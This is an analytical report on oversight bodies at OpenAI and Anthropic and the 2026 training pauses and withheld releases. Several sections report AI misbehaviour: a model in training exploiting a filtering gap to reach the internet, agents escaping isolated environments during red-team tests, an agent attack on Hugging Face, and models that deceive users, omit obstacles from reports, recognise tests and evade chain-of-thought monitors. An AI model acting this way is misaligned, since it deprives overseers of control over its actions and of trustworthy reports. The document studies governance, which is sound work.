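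Anthropic probably gave up more when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, because the model was finished and its own staff found it extremely useful. In June Anthropic released a version that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes as safer. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The public waited about two months for a model of this class, and Anthropic itself set the condition for ending the wait.

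Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) reportedly encouraged the company to restrict Mythos Preview. If so, this is the best sign so far that the trust can influence a release without the power to order one. Anthropic's charter then entitled the trust to choose a majority of the directors, so managers had good reason to listen. But the encouragement is weak evidence of influence if managers already wanted to restrict the release. It would help to know who raised the idea first, and whether anyone senior had argued for a general release. The final decision belonged to Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In its announcement, the company described the decision as Anthropic's and did not credit the trust or the board.

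### Two interventions by the US government

Congress has not given any agency a general power to approve AI models before release, but in June 2026 the Trump administration intervened in launches by two companies. Its directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of launching them. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit an upcoming launch.

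Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners because of cybersecurity concerns. The request grew out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office. Altman told OpenAI's staff about it on Wednesday, June 24, and said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. According to Stan, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

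OpenAI could in principle have refused, since this was a request and not an order. But it had just seen Anthropic lose two products to a directive, and Altman was already explaining to staff how the approvals would work. It's fair to say that the government proposed the delay and management chose to cooperate. There is no public sign that the SSC had a role, although it could have required a similar staggered release under its own authority.

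Pressure from a government and pressure from an ethics board have different aims. A government worried about hackers may be satisfied once it has approved the list of customers, even if the model behaves badly inside the company. An ethics board is supposed to care about that behavior as well. A government can also act against several companies at once, which no company's ethics board can do.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

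Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, describes a pause that began before the better-known ones. OpenAI had stopped its staff from using a model designed to work on open-ended tasks for long periods. The model's mathematical work had led to the disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things its users didn't want. Internal monitoring found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had restored limited access by July 22. It is unclear when the pause started or who ordered it.

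OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. The case Tarre describes does not necessarily contradict this, because stopping employees from using a model is different from stopping its development.

OpenAI has explained the cause of the two-week pause in slightly different ways. Fortune reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also writes that after the incident it acted on its commitment to slow or stop work it can't make safe enough, and gives the pause as the example. Both accounts could be accurate if the incident caused the pause and the safeguards had a wider purpose. OpenAI says the pause did not halt all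 its research.

OpenAI resumed training on a smaller scale after strengthening its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses and extending its monitoring. These changes took more than two weeks' work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That use will continue after the pause, so the length of the pause alone understates the sacrifice.

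OpenAI called a second stop on August 7, pausing the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On August 18, many of the affected workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems.

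A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. It would be strange if OpenAI had told the White House but not the SSC, which oversees such decisions. However, OpenAI's main posts on the pauses, from August 18 and September 1, don't mention the committee. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters on August 18, according to Axios, but there is no public record of who gave the order.

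OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. It hasn't published when the large run would otherwise have started, so outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards because its framework had never specified what a Critical model needed. If that is right, OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting while it was waiting to restart. Managers in that position will be tempted to require whatever they can finish soon. But they may also understand the danger much better than they did a year earlier, so conditions written late aren't necessarily weak. An independent body could have helped by approving the conditions before the engineers started work on them.

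### The evidence behind Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, starting with some cybersecurity customers. It had decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it published a fair amount of evidence. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol, running without its public safeguards, targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

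Other results were less reassuring. Monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour outweighed these problems and ended the delay. That judgment is defensible, but another committee might have waited.

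On a call about the release of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said OpenAI must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it isn't confident enough in a model's safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

### The 11-day pause in September

On September 20 a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to ask a public chatbot for help. The chatbot didn't identify the person and asked for more information. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the model wasn't supposed to be able to reach the internet.

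A person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the task ran for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Staff were confused because an automatic shutdown they expected had not happened. If the alert was top-priority, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit by about two hours in one of the rule's first known tests.

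OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models, though accounts differ on when. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to Friday, September 25, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. But OpenAI later wrote that work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20. Most likely, OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident and announced the pause five days later, but it may instead have widened a smaller pause on September 25.

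If the work stopped within hours of the incident, staff or managers probably made the decision, whereas a part-time committee could more easily have had a say over five days. There is no public evidence that the decision was influenced by Paul Christiano, who had joined the SSC on September 9 and has written that developers may need to slow down.

Whoever made the decision, OpenAI became much quicker to halt work between June and September. In June, its staff let cyber tests continue despite suspicious activity. In September, a single unauthorised question to a chatbot contributed to a halt in training the company's best models.

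OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no test that an outsider could apply. In practice, the company moved training onto stored copies of web pages, tightened network controls and had teams of AI agents try to break out, guided by code and hints from its researchers.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited, then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find more gaps. Waiting until no gap could exist would probably mean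 never restarting, so any decision to restart required a judgment like this.

But OpenAI made the judgment alone, whereas a drug company on clinical hold would have had to wait for the regulator to accept its fixes. OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

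### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28, during the training pause, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits of its task or on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a model that never oversteps may give up whenever a task gets difficult, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but more likely to go too far.

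The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The Journal also reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model follows people's intentions. It also showed "higher levels of deception", meaning it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done.

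Altman made the problem sound less serious. According to reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, he told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety tests, that OpenAI was mostly being extra careful and that the model posed no big, frightening risk. He added that OpenAI had held models back before. His account and the Journal's could both be true, since a small drop in a test score can reflect more deception. But Altman was about to give a keynote speech, which gave him a reason to play down the problem, and the public can't see the scores.

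Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. This looks like an internal safety process that worked, since managers responded by withholding the product a few weeks before launch. Altman defended the decision publicly, so it can reasonably be counted as management's. None of the published explanations mentions the SSC, although its final review of each model might have been an obvious point at which to stop this one.

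The halt also cost OpenAI less than it could have, because GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, stayed on sale. The day after the announcement, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and a line of always-on AI agents, as CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Its executives were due at the White House that day to discuss AI safety. OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a model it had nearly finished, but the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if the unsafe model were its only answer to a rival.

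### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, 50 days after the announcement. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that this was just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The new model reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model OpenAI released to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, including tighter limits on access to versions that refuse fewer requests and more monitoring for unauthorised behaviour.

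The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This tendency resembles one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been milder this time, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparison that would show whether it was.

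The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI requires a new model to be roughly as safe as the one it already sells. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less safe than its predecessor, and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about as safe. This standard is practical, because replacing a model with an equally safe one seems to add little risk. But a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so it must misbehave less often than its predecessor to be equally safe.

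The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That seems plausible, because if a model behaves better when it notices a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Outside organisations, including Britain's AI Security Institute, also tested the model before release. That helps, but a model that can recognise OpenAI's tests may recognise theirs too.

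OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model's work on spreadsheets, law and science, and a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who gave the release final approval. The SSC oversees release decisions, so it could have stopped this one. It is not public whether the SSC asked questions first, as Kolter said it often did.

### Anthropic's pauses, and the companies that say less

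In August Anthropic saw no need to pause as OpenAI had. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments in 2026 and froze changes to all of them in April. In November it delayed the first stage of training for its next model.

Amodei's public explanation suggests that management decided on the November delay. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said who decided on the earlier pauses or described any role for the trust in them. In February the company had said publicly that it couldn't promise to pause alone, but nine months later it chose to do so. It deserves credit for that choice, though it can end the delay whenever its managers are satisfied.

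Every case in the table below comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. They may stop work more often than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, or they may only disclose it more often. Not For Private Gain notes that Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems, and Google's Launch Review forum makes its decisions in private. A company that fixes a model and releases it a month late may never disclose that it had planned an earlier release.

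In the table, "none known" means only that no role for the SSC, the trust or the board of directors has become public.

| Date | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length | On record as deciding | Board's known role | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | OpenAI | Release of two models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The SSC, which requested both delays | Formal requests; its questions delayed other models | Undisclosed |
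| July 2025 | OpenAI | Release of an open-weight model | Need for more safety tests | Under four weeks | Management (Altman) | None known | More testing |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Skill at exploiting software flaws | About two months, until a safer version | Undisclosed, probably management | Trustees reportedly encouraged it | Safer version |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Lack of a monitor | Several weeks | Undisclosed | None known | Working monitor |
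| June 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already on sale | Directive on foreign nationals | Unclear | US government; management shut off the models | None known | Compliance with the directive |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | Government's cybersecurity concerns | Unclear | US government asked; management cooperated | None known | Government approval, customer by customer |
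| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Behaviour that tests had missed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known | Limited, monitored access |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | July security incident and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Undisclosed | Oversees the investigation; no known role in the pause | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
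| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyberattack ability | Varied; much of it still paused on August 18 | Undisclosed | None known | Move to more secure systems |
| Until August 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Largest reinforcement learning run | Need for evidence that safeguards worked | Start date undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known | New safety and security requirements in place |
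| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Undisclosed | None known | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on alignment tests | Permanent; successor released after 50 days | Management (Altman and Jain explained it) | None known | None; OpenAI replaced the model |
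| November 2026 | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | Safety concerns | At least six weeks | Management (Amodei) | None known | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

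## Why might a body that can halt work not do so?

A board that never halts anything may be uninformed, short of staff, dependent on the company or worried about the financial damage. It may also think a halt would only help a rival, or have so much influence over managers that it rarely needs to order one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best test of these explanations, because it clearly has the power to halt releases and has acknowledged only two formal requests for a delay. The absence of halts by Anthropic's trust needs less explanation, because the trust can't order one.

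### Members who learn too late

The SSC reviews models before release, so it presumably knows about launches in advance. It may know much less about training and testing, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in OpenAI's tests had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. A team noticed the messages that month but didn't understand what they meant. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on the tests involved in the attack, and the company took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

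Managers couldn't have told the SSC about things they hadn't noticed, but staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests by June 27, and somebody could have told the SSC then. In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain wrote that the public doesn't know whether anyone did, or whether the SSC played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

In a July statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing its review of the attack, but this doesn't show what the committee knew in June. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not publicly commented on the incidents by September 11, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. OpenAI had also not replied when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

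The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. One test of this explanation is how many of those cases the SSC heard about, and how soon. Ignorance would be a poor explanation for any failure to act if the SSC heard about most of them within days, but a very good one if it heard about only a few.

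The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents despite subpoenas. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with the state, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The SSC should get information more easily than an attorney general suing the company, but it still depends on somebody handing over the records.

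Employees could warn the SSC directly, but a recent dispute may make them more cautious. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It said they had broken company policies and the trust their work required, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three responded in a public letter. OpenAI didn't say what information they had shared, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Warning the SSC about a danger is different from telling an outside group, but employees who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs may still hesitate to do it.

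The committee may also get evidence from outside assessors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessors could show the SSC evidence that management hadn't selected, though it is unclear whether they will report to the committee.

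### Part-time members without known staff

All the SSC's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on grants and general operations. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. The coalition rated OpenAI's for-profit company "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources.

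If each of the committee's five members gave it one day a week, they would do the work of one full-time employee. That is very little time to follow every new model, its safeguards and dozens of security incidents. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, so the committee may also have had fewer specialists inside the company to ask.

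However, OpenAI could have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. The coalition has asked for figures on funding, personnel and access to technology, which would show whether OpenAI had done so.

A lack of staff also doesn't have to mean fewer halts. If managers have to wait for the committee's approval, an overworked committee will delay releases. It will let releases through only if it feels obliged to answer by launch day or if the rules treat silence as approval. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed models, which suggests that managers do wait, at least sometimes.

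Even with more staff, the committee might still know less about the models than the people building them. In a 2026 Arizona State Law Journal article, Weiss distinguishes technical skill, which helps directors predict how a system will behave, from policy skill, which helps them predict its effects on society. Founders usually know more about their own technology than outside directors do, especially before there is a product to examine.

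Outsiders who lack expertise may approve a dangerous product because they trust the founders too much, or block a safe one because they suspect the founders' motives. Weiss argues that blocking a safe product also harms society. A lack of expertise should therefore lead to some unnecessary halts, so it can't by itself explain why there are so few halts.

### Members who depend on the company

Members may hesitate to halt a release if doing so would anger the people who decide whether they keep their seats. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, so management has less direct influence over them.

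Independence from management may not be enough to make trustees assertive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reviews research on companies owned by foundations. Some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to protect the foundation's mission. But these companies also do better when the foundation's directors feel like owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to feel that way, because they serve one-year terms and two of the first five left early.

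Business ties could also make a member dependent on the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A supplier's shareholders gain if OpenAI keeps growing and may lose if it slows down. There is no public evidence that this affected any of D'Angelo's votes, and a long halt would matter much to Cerebras only if it reduced OpenAI's demand for chips.

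Paul Christiano's appointment is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't choose only members who will go along with it. On the day he joined the committee, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The *Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move. Even if it was, it gave a critic a vote and access to information that he didn't have before, though he can't win a vote alone.

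### Amoral drift

The Harvard chapter argues that financial pressure can override a board's concern for safety even if its members are honest. "Amoral drift" is a company's gradual loss of its social aims under market pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described it in 2017 at companies with many small shareholders.

Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because a few shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds. The directors expect this, so they pollute first to raise the share price and keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that their legal duty is to maximise the value of the shares.

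Hart and Zingales suggested protecting directors from shareholders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of that idea. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders are the wrong people to guard against. AI companies need scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power. A young company can't pay for all of this in cash, so it pays partly in shares or other claims on future profits.

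Those claims change what employees and suppliers want. An employee who gets only a salary has a reason to prefer a stable company that avoids big risks, while one who could become rich from a successful launch has more reason to accept those risks. The chapter calls employees and suppliers with such claims "superstakeholders". They can do more damage than ordinary shareholders because the company can't function without their work or computers. Rules that limit shareholders' votes don't stop superstakeholders from leaving. The board may therefore have to choose between giving up a safety measure and losing the company.

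The chapter's main example is the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, though its account is, by its own description, partly speculation. OpenAI's valuation had nearly tripled in about a year, so employees had a lot to lose. The premise about pay is fairly solid, but it is less certain that employees who could leave would do so over a halt, which would threaten them much less than Altman's dismissal did.

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence against the strong version of the theory, that pressure from employees, investors and suppliers makes halts impossible. Managers probably ordered most of the pauses, and they need to keep these groups happy at least as much as the SSC does. The pauses don't rule out a weaker version, that the pressure discourages long halts or ones that disrupt customers, because most were short and customers could keep using existing models.

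Continuing development can also be expensive. California wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits from practices that the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press. After a serious accident, even directors who care only about money may favour a pause. The theory therefore best explains a failure to pause before an accident, when the cost of stopping is obvious but the company can only guess how much continuing will cost.

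### How an honest overseer could give in

Weiss explains how financial pressure could change the decision of an overseer who cares only about society. The overseer may have formal control, such as a veto or a majority of the board. But investors, suppliers and founders have informal control if the company can't survive without them.

In Weiss's example, a safety feature would add 10 units to a product's net value to society. The company is nearly out of money, and its investor threatens to let it fail unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. If the company fails, the product is worth nothing to society.

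| Product's value without the feature | Value with it | Overseer's choice without the threat | Result under the threat | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release, worth 0 | No release, worth 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature, worth 5 | Company fails, worth 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature, worth 15 | Release without the feature, worth 5 | 10 |

The overseer gives in only when the less safe product would still do more good than harm. The board would then be making the best choice it had, though an outsider who saw it abandon a safety measure might reasonably suspect corruption.

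This can explain why a well-meaning board might accept weaker safeguards, but not why it would knowingly approve a product that does more harm than good. In the second row, the overseer lets the company fail rather than approve such a product. A board that does approve one must either have misjudged it or care about something besides society's interests.

The investor's threat also has to be believable, and the several large backers of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a great deal if either company failed. The companies' dependence on computing power may be a more serious weakness, because a large supplier is harder to replace quickly than an investor. Weiss warns against judging these structures from just two companies and focuses on whether their logic works. On that question the argument is persuasive, since a veto does not give a board money or computers.

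### Rivals that continue

An honest member might also vote against a halt for fear that a less careful company would take the lead. OpenAI's mission-only rule doesn't prevent this if the member believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in front.

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. But according to The Free Press Journal, it says it paused its most capable models in September even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Competition therefore doesn't prevent every halt, but it may make halts shorter, because an 11-day pause is easier to accept than one that lasts until a rival has released two new models.

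Competition can also leave too little time for objections. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left in 2026 and criticised its habit of fixing problems only after they appear. Robinson thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This is one former employee's view, and it was not about the SSC, but a part-time committee would probably struggle even more with that pace.

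If rivalry is the main explanation, the SSC should be more willing to halt a model when OpenAI is clearly ahead or when its competitors have also paused. If the committee is uninformed, competitors' behaviour should make little difference.

### A veto that managers rarely test

The best reply to all these explanations is that a credible veto changes what managers submit. Suppose they know the SSC will refuse any model that hides its mistakes from users in more than 2% of tests. A team whose model does this in 5% of tests will fix it before asking for approval, or drop it. The committee might then approve every model it sees, even though its veto has made some of them safer.

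Kolter's testimony partly supports this reply, because managers have a reason to prepare answers if they expect the committee's questions to delay a model. The two formal requests may also have convinced managers that the committee was willing to use its power.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also fits this account, since managers dropped a model that the SSC might have refused. But no public evidence shows that they were thinking about the committee, and they may simply have disliked the test results.

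Deterrence works only if managers need the committee's approval, know roughly what it will refuse, and believe that it will follow through. Managers do need its approval for releases, but it is much less clear that anyone needed the SSC's approval to resume cyber tests on July 7. A veto over releases also gives staff little reason to be careful with tests that the committee never reviews. Deterrence is therefore a plausible explanation for why there is little record of the committee blocking releases, but a poor explanation for what happened before the Hugging Face attack.

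### What 20 releases without a halt can show

Outsiders can learn little about a board's effectiveness from the fact that it has never halted a release. If an effective board has a 5% chance of halting each release it reviews, and its decisions are independent of one another, the chance that it approves 20 releases in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now suppose that only one halt in ten becomes public. The chance that a given release leads to a halt that outsiders hear about falls to 0.5%, and the chance that they hear about none in 20 releases is 0.995^20, or about 90%. If the board is captive, meaning that it never stops anything management wants, outsiders will always hear about none.

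| Kind of board | Chance that outsiders hear of no halt in 20 releases |
|---|---|
| Effective, and every halt becomes public | 36% |
| Effective, and one halt in ten becomes public | 90% |
| Captive | 100% |

Someone who starts out thinking that the board is equally likely to be effective or captive should put the chance that it is captive at about 74% after 20 releases with no publicly known halt, if every halt becomes public. If only one in ten does, the chance rises to just 52.5%, and it would take about 205 such releases to provide as much evidence as 20 would under full disclosure.

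The numbers are invented, and real releases aren't independent, because the same team may repeat a mistake or learn from it. Deterrence would make the absence of public halts even less informative, since an effective board might formally halt far fewer than 5% of releases. But a public halt can be strong evidence. In this example, a captive board never orders a halt, so a single confirmed one would show that the board isn't captive. The SSC's two requests are weaker evidence, because a board that avoids serious conflict might still ask for a short delay that managers don't mind.

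### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal records could reveal much more than a longer list of quiet releases.

| Observation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Minutes in which members first hear about an incident weeks later | Late information |
| Questions that members dropped because nobody had time to examine the data | Lack of staff |
| Votes in which Kolter and Christiano want a halt and members who also direct the company don't | Dependence on the company |
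| Warnings about investors or staff leaving, followed by a weaker safety condition | Financial pressure |
| Approvals justified by a competitor's coming launch | Rivalry |
| Costly conditions on releases, or models that teams changed because they expected a refusal | Deterrence |

A single piece of evidence could mislead. Managers may present a safeguard they had already planned as a condition the committee imposed. Comparing the release plan before and after the committee saw it would help detect this. Unanimous approval could mean that the members were beholden to management or that the model was safe, so a dissenting vote is more informative, especially if the minutes include the reasons. The dates when members received test results would also show whether they had a real chance to object.

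Investigations may make some of these records public. Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI in September for documents on how it had handled rogue AI activity, and complained that the company had redacted important details about the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. California's lawsuit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company as defendants, so the state may seek the SSC's records.

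OpenAI could also publish some of this itself, such as when it told the SSC about each incident and what the committee did in response. That record would reveal little about how the models work, and it could show whether the committee's main problem is a lack of information or a reluctance to act on it.

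## How do the designs compare, and what would make a halt easier to order?

Late on a Friday, testers at an AI company find that a model in training has crossed a capability threshold for cyberattacks. The safeguards that the company's safety framework requires won't be ready for weeks. Management suspects the test was faulty and wants to keep training over the weekend while staff repeat the test.

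A model can do a lot of harm before part-time overseers act, because somebody has to find them, explain the result and get them to vote. In July 2026 OpenAI's models took more than 17,000 separate actions in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain.

### One Friday under four designs

The members of an advisory council probably wouldn't hear about the test that weekend. Nobody has a duty to call them, and managers who have already decided to continue have little reason to ask outsiders. If a tester did reach them, even a unanimous vote would have no legal effect. They could resign in protest, as most of Axon's board did, but they probably couldn't tell the public why.

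A management committee would hear about a problem first, because the testers work for its members. It could also act fastest. If the head of the computing clusters is a member, they can stop the run with one phone call and explain it to colleagues afterward. But the chief executive can restart the run just as quickly. A member who objects is opposing their own boss, and perhaps most of the committee.

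A committee of a nonprofit's board, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), could maintain a halt all weekend over the chief executive's objection. Somebody would have to call its chair, and its authority would have to cover training, which is uncertain at OpenAI. With all five members on the call, three votes would be enough to stop the run. Under Delaware's default rules, three of the five make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two votes would be enough if only three members joined.

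The trustees of a trust like Anthropic's couldn't stop the training run themselves. They could ask the company's directors to stop it, but they would have to persuade at least one director whom the trust hadn't chosen on its own.

| Design | Who hears on Friday | Who can order a stop | Votes needed | Who can overrule or replace the body | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Probably none of its members | Management only | No vote binds the company | Management can ignore or close it | Only if members speak out |
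| Management committee | Its members | The member in charge of the run, or the committee | Often no formal vote | The chief executive | Probably only through a leak |
| Nonprofit board committee | Its chair, if somebody calls | The committee, if its power covers training | Three of five, if all attend | The nonprofit's board, within its legal commitments | Perhaps months later |
| Trust that elects directors | The trustees, if somebody calls | The company's board of directors | Four of seven directors, if all attend | Founders and other shareholders, if enough of them agree | Perhaps, if a director leaves |

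The management committee is the fastest of the four, and the nonprofit committee is the hardest for management to overrule. A company could combine these strengths by letting on-call staff stop a run but only the nonprofit committee restart it.

Whoever had the power to stop the run might still spend the weekend arguing about whether the model had crossed the threshold. A body that has to wait until everyone accepts a test result will rarely stop anything in time, because experts can disagree about it for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed its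 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Five questions about a board's design

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask what such a board should be responsible for, what its legal structure should be, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and what resources it needs. They consider risk reduction in general and don't think one design suits every company. But all five choices affect how likely a board is to order a halt.

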